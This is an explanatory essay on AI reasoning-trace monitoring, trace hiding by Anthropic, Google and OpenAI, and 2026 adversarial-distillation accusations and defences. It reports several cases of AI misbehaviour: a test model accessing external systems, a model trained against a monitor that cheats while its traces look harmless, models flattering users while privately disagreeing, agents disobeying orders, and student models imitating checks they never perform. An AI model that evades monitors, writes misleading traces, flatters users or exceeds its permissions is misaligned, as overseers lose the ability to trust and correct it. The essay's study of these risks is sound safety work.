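OpenAI still relies on traces internally. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was expanding its monitoring of them after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test. By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the monitoring system had four automated layers: probes that read the activations (the numbers inside the network while it runs), a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent that looks into suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation of those cases. People respond to the findings. Such a system can still partly work if traces become less informative.

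Chains of thought became less informative with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra performs better than earlier models but is harder to monitor. A commentary, *Astra is hard to monitor*, attributes some of this difficulty to recurrent depth, a design in which a model runs information through some of its layers more than once before writing a token. If a model runs its whole stack of 100 layers four times, it can take 400 consecutive steps per token instead of 100, so it can do more tasks without writing anything down. OpenAI believes that Astra uses little recurrent depth and that the damage to monitoring so far is minimal. According to the commentary, recurrent depth probably does not explain all of the difficulty.

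The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitoring usually means that one advanced model reviews another's actions and reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Three days later, draganover (2026) wrote in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring traces.

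Training might also repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model for traces that are informative about its own output. Their measure is mutual information. For a prompt *X*, a trace *C* and an output *Y*, the information that the trace adds to the prompt is

$$I(C;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

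where *H* is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model cheats on half of its attempts at a task. A reader who knows only the task is uncertain by one bit. If the trace always gives the cheating away, the uncertainty drops to zero and the trace is worth one bit. If the model writes the same sort of trace whether or not it cheats, the trace is worth nothing.

Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models with degraded traces, one of which had been trained against a monitor, much like OpenAI's model of March 2025. Monitorability improved in all three. Their method uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to fool one. This suggests that OpenAI's advice to leave traces alone is too broad, because the effect depends on what the training rewards. However, the method does not ensure that people can understand the traces, since a trace in a private code could still carry plenty of information about the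 output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* treats legibility as a separate problem, and adds that nobody yet knows how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

### Anthropic and Google switch to summaries

Anthropic initially let users read its model's reasoning "in raw form" when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It said that this made answers easier to check, that researchers had found contradictions between reasoning and answers useful for detecting deception, and that people found the traces interesting to read.

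Anthropic had not trained the traces to have Claude's usual personality, so users might find them detached or half-baked. In rare cases it encrypted passages on subjects such as dangerous weapons and told the user that the rest of the trace was unavailable. OpenAI could have used the same arrangement for o1. Anthropic did not mention copying, but it named three other drawbacks: the traces might not reflect the model's actual reasoning, people could use them to design jailbreaks, and a model that learned people could see its thoughts might start to hide some of them.

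Three months later, Anthropic introduced summaries with the Claude 4 models. The change was small at first. Anthropic said a smaller model would condense long traces, which was necessary only about 5% of the time because most were short enough to show in full. Developers who needed raw traces could contact its sales team. The documentation, which Willison quoted at the time, gave the vaguer reason of "preventing misuse".

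By late 2026 the documentation no longer included these exceptions. Anthropic now warns that some models may refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer, and that the API labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". In *Preserved thinking*, a help page about restrictions introduced in 2026, Anthropic finally explains that it encrypts traces to stop others from training models on them. It argues that a copied model can gain Claude's capabilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

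Google made its change in the same week of May 2025 as Anthropic, replacing Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, senior product manager Logan Kilpatrick called the change "purely cosmetic" and said very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app. Google presented the summaries to developers as a first step towards access to the reasoning through its API.

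Developers protested losing access to Gemini's raw thoughts in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum. They had used the thoughts to find where the model misread an instruction or made a false assumption, and then corrected the prompt. One wanted to check that the model was following long custom instructions. Another pointed out that customers could no longer verify how many tokens they were paying for. Several said the model was franker in its thoughts than in its answers. It might write in its thoughts that the user was clearly wrong, then praise the user's idea in the answer. One developer said DeepSeek's R1 had become more valuable to them than Gemini.

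Google's staff accepted much of this, conceding in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging. Another reply in the thread predicted that raw thoughts could become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models take more steps by themselves. One user suspected that Google's real aim was to keep competitors from training on the thoughts. This was plausible, since Muennighoff and colleagues had trained their student model on Gemini's traces in February. But Kilpatrick's explanation was about user experience, and a later reply said only that product teams had to weigh "a lot of pros and cons".

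The complaints have changed as customers have given models more freedom to act. In a developer's note from November, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that a trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. Customers who see the trace in time can stop the agent before it deletes something. Without the trace, they have to wait for the action or rely on the provider's monitor to detect the problem.

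### Hidden traces, open weights and copies

Whether a trace is useful for oversight depends on who can read it, who actually does, and who could have changed it.

| | Closed model with hidden traces | Open-weight model | Student trained on another model's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the traces | the provider, and outsiders it admits | anyone who runs the model | anyone who runs the student |
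| Who does read them | the provider's monitors | possibly nobody | possibly nobody |
| Who can retrain the model | the provider | anyone | its developer, and anyone else if the weights are open |
| What a reader takes on trust | the provider's account of its traces and training | that nobody has trained this copy to write harmless-looking traces | that the borrowed style reflects how the student works |

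A closed provider can monitor every conversation on its servers, which nobody can do for a downloaded model, but outsiders depend on what the provider chooses to tell them. In 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let rewards depend on reasoning traces in some training runs, against its own policy. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models, all already released. An automated system found the mistake. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

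Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined that analysis from outside OpenAI and concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. The review is useful, but it relied on OpenAI's own investigation and its choice to disclose the mistake. Customers saw only summaries, so they could not have discovered the mistake or its effects.

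Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as R1 can read every trace, but a company that uses it to answer customers may never look at one. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model. Repeating OpenAI's March 2025 experiment on an open-weight model would produce a version that cheats while its traces look harmless, and its users might not know that it differs from the original. Evidence that the original's traces are informative therefore does not necessarily apply to a modified copy.

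A further problem is that a student trained on another model's traces may learn to imitate the wording of a check without performing one. Reinforcement learning selected R1's traces because they led to correct answers, so the reasoning in them had to contribute to those answers. Fine-tuning teaches the student to predict each word of the trace, and predicting "let me check this" counts just as much if no real check follows. In an extreme case, the student that Li and colleagues trained on shuffled steps wrote "Wait" when it had nothing to reconsider.

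The student may also learn its teacher's omissions. If the teacher follows a hint in a question but doesn't mention it in the trace, the student is trained on the question, that trace and the answer the hint suggested. Training on many such examples would teach the student to leave hints out even if it had no such tendency before.

On the other hand, a good student's trace must contribute to its answers. Students solve competition problems that their base models usually fail, and they do so by first writing thousands of tokens. Like their teachers, they have a fixed number of layers, which limits how much sequential computation they can do without writing out intermediate steps. A student's trace is therefore probably most informative on problems it can't solve without one, and least informative about influences such as a hint or a tendency to please the user.

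Direct comparisons of a student's faithfulness with its teacher's are hard to find. Hartman and colleagues measured how similarly a student and its teacher read one text, which doesn't establish that the student's own traces report what led to its answers. OpenAI's December evaluations came closer because they included a distilled student, DeepSeek's R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but they compared it with OpenAI's own models and those of other companies, and did not include its teacher.

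The findings of Pachocki and colleagues give some reason for concern, because students are trained to reason entirely on text written by another model. If such text also increases a model's control over its traces in distillation, students might be better than their teachers at writing misleading traces. Researchers could test this with fairly little work by running the hint test and OpenAI's control test on R1 and its six published students.

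### The case for showing traces and the case for hiding them

Much of the published research on monitoring has relied on traces that outsiders could read. Anthropic ran its hint test on its own model and R1. OpenAI's December evaluations could include only outside models whose developers gave access to full traces, and it chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the distilled DeepSeek student and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Some experiments also need the weights. OpenAI used two families of open-weight models to study how model size affects control over traces, and Bakker and Anwar had to retrain their models.

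When more people read the traces, they also find more kinds of problem. OpenAI's monitors check for misbehaviour that OpenAI has anticipated, whereas developers on Google's forum noticed flattery and misread instructions in the course of their work. A provider also has less reason to look for wasteful traces, because it bills the customer for them.

The best safety argument for hiding traces is still that developers feel pressure to make traces presentable when people will read them, as DeepSeek did with R1's. But a developer can resist that pressure, as Anthropic did when it published Claude 3.7's reasoning without giving it the usual personality training. Hiding traces also does not remove every source of pressure, since OpenAI's accidental rewards affected traces that customers never saw.

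Anthropic's newer argument, that copied models lose safeguards, is stronger, because student models do often lose their teachers' refusals. But it is an argument against public access, and it is much weaker against giving access to auditors or academic groups that sign an agreement not to train on the traces. Anthropic suggested another compromise in 2025, training a model to answer truthfully about its reasoning without showing the trace by default.

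Public research on reasoning traces now depends mostly on open-weight models and older closed ones. This was less of a problem in early 2025, when R1 was close to the best models and worked in much the same way. If developers of closed models adopt designs such as recurrent depth and developers of open models don't, experiments on open models will become a poor guide to the systems that most need monitoring.

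## 2026: accusations that closed models were copied

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying its models soon after R1 came out in January 2025. It first raised its concerns privately, according to Taipei Times (2026), so outsiders had no evidence to examine. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, discussed the matter publicly that same month, as Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, DeepSeek was accused of obtaining reasoning traces that OpenAI's API does not show to customers. Providers now use the term "adversarial distillation" for distilling a closed model against its provider's terms.

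DeepSeek came closest to answering the accusation in September 2025, when it wrote in the supplement to its Nature paper that OpenAI's text had entered V3-Base's training data only by accident, through web pages. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data. This is weak support for his claim, because external data need not come from OpenAI.

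R1-Zero came close to o1's AIME score without imitating any reasoning traces, which is evidence that R1 did not get its mathematical ability from o1. Text from OpenAI's models could still have helped earlier, when DeepSeek trained V3-Base, or later, when it turned the model into a readable and useful assistant.

### Three disclosures in February 2026

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using their outputs to train R1's successor, according to Taipei Times. In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways to reach its models through third parties that masked the source of the requests, and that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs for distillation. Readers have to take OpenAI's word for the link between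 the accounts and DeepSeek. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Google reported in the same month that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its reasoning. Google did not say who was behind the campaign, although Mahmood and Wildeford both list Google among the companies that accused Chinese developers. The volume is large enough to matter for training a small model. Muennighoff and colleagues sent Gemini fewer questions for s1, and Guha and colleagues greatly improved a 7B student with 100,000 examples.

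On 23 February, Anthropic published the most detailed of the three disclosures, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its terms of service.

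| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic | Why Anthropic named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe answers | request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | request metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
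| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding and tool use | request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product roadmap |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%, but DeepSeek's requests were the most varied. In some, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In others, it wrote inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these replies to train its own models to avoid censored subjects, a behavior that American companies worry about inheriting from Chinese models.

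Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on its first day, so the match between the campaign's timing and MiniMax's roadmap is better evidence, although Anthropic did not publish the dates.

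Anthropic published the totals, its reasons for naming each company and one prompt that resembles those it saw. It did not publish account records or internet addresses, but said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Anthropic had a reason to withhold the records and addresses, since publishing them could help other copiers avoid detection. Without them, the public has to rely on Anthropic's statement that it made the attributions with "high confidence". None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

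### Alibaba, Zhipu and the July campaign against OpenAI

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US lawmakers in June. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

Anthropic made the next accusations on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic now attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

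The two figures for Alibaba are compatible, but they can't be added because they cover overlapping periods. The first, 28.8 million exchanges, averages about 640,000 a day. Even if all of those exchanges fell in May and early June, 122 million of the second figure would remain for the following eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. Daily traffic would have more than tripled after the period covered by the letter.

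In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies, including Xiaomi and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), of distilling Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some had fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to it, or bought transcripts from resellers. Because these prompts come from real people, they would lack the repetitive structure that Anthropic had described in February as a hallmark of distillation, and would be harder to tell from normal use.

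Anthropic's accusation raised a question of privacy for Chinese readers. *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, put the alleged leak of Chinese users' data in its headline and named DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot. Caixin also reported that China's commerce ministry had rejected accusations of industrial-scale distillation as baseless in fact and in law. The ministry was responding to US officials, who had made similar accusations that week, and not to Anthropic.

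OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, an account of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July. The account defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. OpenAI called the campaign "consistent with" adversarial distillation. It could see people collecting reasoning, but not what they did with it afterwards. OpenAI said they had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations.

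OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, which is a narrower claim than saying Moonshot ran the whole campaign. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence even for the narrower claim.

### From an account to a trained model

To show that a company copied a model, an accuser has to establish that certain accounts are connected, that the company controls them, that it wanted the outputs for training, and that it then trained a model on them. The model's provider has good evidence for the first step, because it can see shared payment methods and requests that arrive at the same times, and sometimes for the second. By the fourth step it has almost none, because it can't observe training on another company's computers.

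The market in access makes the second step harder. Uren, drawing on Zilan Qian's profile of this market, describes a chain of suppliers who register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. If a check requires a live person, agents may travel to poorer countries to recruit one. "Transfer stations" then pass requests from Chinese customers to Anthropic and hide the requests' origin. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price.

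Transfer stations keep prices low partly by selling records of their customers' requests and Claude's responses, which model developers buy for distillation. If a student in Shanghai asks Claude for help with a program through a reseller's account, the answer may end up in the training data of a company that never contacted Anthropic. Anthropic would see the reseller's account and perhaps the student's question, but not the sale. A count of exchanges from accounts linked to a company could therefore miss some of the data the company trained on. The count could also include requests unrelated to training. Anthropic found that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

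Even a correctly identified customer may have an innocent purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the main techniques in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and acknowledges that each also has benign uses, which makes detection difficult. A company comparing Claude with its own model on thousands of similar problems would produce some of the same patterns.

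Agreement between the accusers is weaker evidence than it seems. US security agencies named several of the same companies in a September advisory, but their conclusions may rest partly on the same data, because Anthropic had been sharing its indicators with the authorities since at least February. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. Those observations would be more independent, but Anthropic did not publish them either.

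The best public evidence for the fourth step comes from Chinese developers' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings in November in a story that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. The plans helped to train a smaller model to organise such teams. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

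An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

These publications show that developers in China train models on the outputs of American models. They do not confirm the large covert campaigns. The Alibaba and Meituan papers are also not evidence that anyone obtained hidden reasoning traces, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not reasoning models.

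### What the volumes amount to as training data

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, wrote the analysis in Interconnects in response to Anthropic's February accusations. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a combined 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax. The table uses the same assumption for the other two companies and also lists two datasets of known size.

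| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 800,000 examples for R1 and its students | 4.3 billion |
| Olmo 3's set for supervised fine-tuning | 20 billion |
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's 16.4 million exchanges | 150 to 400 billion |
| Alibaba's 151 million exchanges | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

Lambert considers the number of tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax substantial and thinks it could meaningfully improve a model's later training. He says it would have been very reasonable to make Olmo 3's fine-tuning set ten times larger, and 200 billion tokens is within his range.

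The assumption about length may be too generous, however, because an agent working on a program usually resends the whole conversation with each request. If a session has 50 exchanges and each adds 500 tokens, the average exchange contains 12,750 tokens, which is within Lambert's range. The session then totals 637,500 tokens, but only 25,000 of them are new text. If all the traffic were like this, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 6 to 16 billion tokens of new text, somewhat less than Olmo 3's set but still more than DeepSeek used for R1. The figure for Alibaba would fall from trillions to between 60 and 150 billion.

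Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. He suspects that a small team ran them as an experiment and that most of the people training DeepSeek's models didn't know. The number of exchanges alone doesn't show whether the effect will be small, because Ye and colleagues raised a model's AIME score by 40 points with 817 examples. But their model had never learned to write long traces, whereas DeepSeek's models had been writing them for more than a year. A few well-chosen examples help most when a model lacks a behaviour altogether, so Lambert's judgement about DeepSeek is probably right, at least for mathematics.

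Lambert says copying gives the largest gains in skills for which a developer has no training process of its own. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted Claude Opus 4.6's skill as an agent, which no other model quite matched when he wrote. He expected Claude's lead to shrink within months, as it had in mathematics, where developers now have many teacher models to choose from. He also warns that a particular teacher's outputs sometimes make a student model worse for unforeseen reasons, so a copier still has to research which outputs to use.

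### Main reason or one factor among several

Reuters also reported in November that US and Chinese officials had discussed the copying during talks in Chengdu in July. US Commerce Department officials warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official.

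A US official familiar with those talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and AsiaOne gives no measurement from either side. Each side also has an interest in its answer, since the US government was about to tighten chip controls further and people close to the developers would naturally prefer to credit their engineers.

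Other commentators fall between these positions. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, wrote that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. An article in Just Security concluded from the February disclosures that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". The two people who spoke to Reuters could accept that conclusion. Lambert thinks Anthropic's concern is fair, but would not call distillation crucial to what the Chinese companies can do.

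Lambert's main argument is that Claude's text cannot replace the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The best models now need a great deal of this training, and most of its computing goes into generating attempts, which must come from the model being trained. But reinforcement learning also needs problems to attempt and a way to score the results, and a closed model can supply both. Anthropic says that copiers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning and to grade answers. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used Claude's grades during a live training run, because DeepSeek had spread its access over so many accounts. He does not address the use of Claude to write tasks in advance.

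Scarce chips make copying more attractive. Lambert observes that a company with money but too few chips can in effect buy computing power through an API, which is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. A former Alibaba engineer similarly told Reuters that once an American model has answered a hard question, a Chinese team can reuse the answer in its own training.

DeepSeek's own experiments suggest that some models need a teacher, a stronger model whose outputs they train on, more than others do. A 32-billion-parameter model did far better with a teacher than with reinforcement learning alone, but the much larger V3-Base did well without one. A developer with a strong large model can therefore make its own teacher for mathematics and has little need for anyone else's. Nobody has published a comparable test for agentic coding, in which a developer trains the same large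 model with and without Claude's outputs, so the claim that distillation is the main reason for China's progress remains unproven.

Part of the disagreement may come from the fact that people usually measure the gap in months. A company that copies a skill in weeks instead of developing it over half a year has narrowed the gap by several months, even if it could have developed the skill itself. So the US official could be right that copying explains much of the narrowing, even if the developers are also right that their ability does not depend on it. Lambert says that copying can help a company catch up much more quickly, but that its effect would be hard to express as a time lag.

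### When the copy has open weights

DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Zhipu have all released open-weight models, many of which show their raw traces. If a company trains a student on a closed model's outputs, improves it with reinforcement learning and publishes the weights, anyone can run the student, collect its traces and train another model on them. This second developer never deals with the closed provider, so it needs no fraudulent accounts and has not agreed to the provider's terms.

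The provider's original traces can stay hidden throughout. If the first student learned only from answers, it would develop its own traces during reinforcement learning, and the second developer would copy those. The provider can detect and block only the first step, so if one company gets past its defences, others can copy from that company's model. Each student may be less capable than its teacher, since DeepSeek's six students all scored below R1. But a student slightly worse than a leading closed model could still be the best teacher with readable traces.

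The usual definitions of adversarial distillation do not cover the second step. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from an open model with a permissive licence as authorised, so under its definition training on R1's traces is authorised, even if DeepSeek trained R1 on stolen reasoning.

Anthropic warned in February that the risk "multiplies" if companies release distilled models openly, because capabilities could spread beyond any government's control and without the original safeguards. It gave no example. The concern about safeguards has some support, since distilled models often fail to learn the refusals of the models they were trained to copy, but the developer of an open copy can add its own safety training.

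In one fully documented case of a closed model's reasoning passing into an open-weight model, Muennighoff and colleagues openly trained s1 on Gemini's raw traces. They published the traces and s1's weights, and anyone can use either to train another model. But the release gave other developers little that they could not already get, because Google still showed Gemini's traces at the time and R1, a stronger model than s1, was already free to download.

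The most important alleged case is R1. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI claimed that DeepSeek had used distillation from American models to train R1 and V3. If so, some of what DeepSeek took has passed through R1's public traces into its six student models, the SYNTHETIC-1 and OpenThoughts datasets, and many later models. DeepSeek has acknowledged only that web pages it trained on contained text from OpenAI's models, which is a much weaker link. To prove more, an investigator would need both the closed provider's records and the released model's training data, which normally belong to two companies with strong reasons not to share them.

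## 2026: whether summaries and altered traces prevent copying

A closed provider controls the text that leaves its servers, although it can't inspect the data that another company trains on. It can send summaries instead of raw traces, alter the traces so that a model trained on them learns less, or block requests that try to extract the hidden text. By late 2026, researchers had tested the first two methods on models they trained themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published figures for the third.

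### What a raw trace adds

Hiding a raw trace would protect nothing if a student learned as much from a summary of it. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, measured the difference with two open-weight teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B. They collected more than 280,000 correct traces from each. Two other language models then shortened every trace, with instructions to keep the essential logical steps, the key insights and the answer. The shortened traces averaged 8.6% to 21.0% of the original length, depending on the teacher and the model that shortened them.

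Griot and colleagues trained students on the raw traces, the shortened traces or the answers alone, and tested them on mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. The table gives the overall accuracy of the Qwen teacher's students with low-rank training.

| Student | Answers alone | Shortened traces (two versions) | Raw traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 39.0% | 50.0% and 50.6% | 52.8% |
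| Llama-3.1, 8B | 59.0% | 62.1% and 62.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 78.1% | 81.5% and 83.0% | 86.2% |

Raw traces gave the best score in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. Griot and colleagues report that students keep up to 96% of the accuracy they reach with raw traces. The 9B Qwen student kept that much, scoring 83.0% against 86.2% with raw traces. The lowest share was 89%, for an 8B Llama student.

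These percentages overstate how well the shortened traces work, because the 9B student keeps 91% of its accuracy when it trains on answers alone. A more informative measure is how much of the raw traces' advantage over plain answers remains after shortening. With the better of the two shortened versions, that share is about 60% for the 9B Qwen student, 46% for the Llama student and 84% for the smallest student.

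The wording of the shortened traces matters as well as their length. When Griot and colleagues cut the raw traces off at the same length, the smaller students usually did worse than with rewritten traces, although the larger ones did about as well. Shortened traces also made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster, and the finished students wrote 3 to 19 times less before answering, so a developer who wants a cheap model might choose them even when the raw traces are available.

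A provider's summaries may teach a model less than text written to preserve every logical step. Zhang and colleagues print an example in which GPT-5.4 mini had to find a number *k* that makes two vectors parallel. In the summary, the model says only that it will compute the two vectors and set up a proportion, but its answer contains every equation in the calculation, ending with *k* = −1/3. Customers want worked answers like this one, so a provider that hides its traces still reveals a good deal of reasoning.

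Anthropic and OpenAI have both compared training on exact traces with training on summaries, using harder tasks. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn describes Anthropic's test in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026). A student model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. One trained on summarised traces solved 71.8%, which means it failed about 44% more often.

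How much protection this gives depends on the student's score before fine-tuning, which Wallstreetcn does not report. If the student initially solved 40%, the summaries alone produced nearly four-fifths of the improvement. If it solved 70%, they produced about a sixth, and hiding the traces prevented most of the improvement.

OpenAI described its own experiment in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), which argues that exact traces need protection for the sake of cybersecurity. It trained students on coding and defensive security work, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. O'Shei reports, without giving scores, that students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries. Both companies have a commercial reason to say that hiding traces works, but their results are consistent with those of Griot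 and colleagues, who used open models.

### Substitutes for hidden traces

Open-weight models weaken this protection because a copier can use them to replace some of what the provider withholds. Zhang and colleagues showed that models trained on open traces can write plausible reasoning for a closed model's visible outputs, and that student models can learn from it. The substitutes don't have to match the hidden traces for this to work. In a test on R1, whose real traces were available for comparison, the substitutes were about 81% as long as the originals and scored 53 out of 100 for overlap in wording.

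Zhang and colleagues trained two small student models on several kinds of text. One of their tests, JEEBench, consists of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Student and test | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | none | 71.2% |
| | answers alone | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, JEEBench | traces of a weak open model | 19.7% |
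| | substitutes for GPT-5.4 mini's traces | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 16.4% |
| | substitutes for GPT-5.4 mini's traces | 52.4% |

The first two rows show why the untuned student matters as a baseline. Training on answers alone lowered the Qwen student's score by ten points on MATH500, a test its developer seems to have optimised it for. A student trained on substitutes could therefore beat the answers-only student by ten points and still be no better than the untuned model, which anyone can download.

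The Llama result probably needs the same correction. Its 36-point gap is the largest in the table, but Meta reported a score of 51.9% for this model at its release in 2024, on the larger test from which MATH500 comes. Meta's prompts and scoring may have differed, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that training on summaries and answers badly damaged the student, while training on substitutes left its score about the same as before training. A copier who got the first result would discard the student and return to the original Llama model.

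Training on answers alone did even more damage when Griot and colleagues updated all of a model's parameters. Their 8B Llama student fell to 18.1%, and their smallest student scored 0.1% because it almost never stopped writing. These failures come from a poor training method, so they don't measure what a competent copier could do with the same answers.

The JEEBench result is better evidence that the closed model passes on something useful, because the substitutes beat the open model's own traces by 12 points. But that open model was a 1.5B model distilled from R1, and a copier could use a far stronger one. The experiment therefore shows that a closed model's answers and summaries add something to weak open traces, but not how much they would add to the best ones.

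Models can already learn to reason at length from R1's traces, so hiding a closed model's traces mainly protects what it does better than any open model. On a problem that no open model can solve, a substitute trace written by a weaker model may connect the question to the correct answer without a valid argument, and a student model gains less from that. Hiding traces should protect most when the visible answer reveals little of the work, as with a single number or a small bug fix that took a long search, and least when the answer is a complete proof.

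### Changing which tokens the teacher chooses

A provider that wants to keep showing traces can try to make them bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) does this while the teacher model generates them. The provider can't know which student model the copier will use, so it picks a small model as a stand-in. It also picks a task to protect.

Let *θ* be the stand-in's parameters and *ℓ*(*θ*) its loss on the protected task, so that a higher loss means worse performance. Suppose a student trains on token *v* after the text *c*. One small training step of size *η* moves its parameters in the direction that makes *v* more probable, and the loss on the protected task changes by about

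$$\ell(\theta') - \ell(\theta) \approx \eta\, \Delta(v), \qquad \Delta(v) = \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(v \mid c)$$

If Δ(*v*) is positive, learning to write *v* at this point makes the student worse at the task. The teacher then draws its next token from an adjusted distribution:

$$q(v \mid c) \;\propto\; p_T(v \mid c)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability, *τ* is the temperature and *λ* sets the strength of the poisoning. With *λ* = 0, the teacher writes normally.

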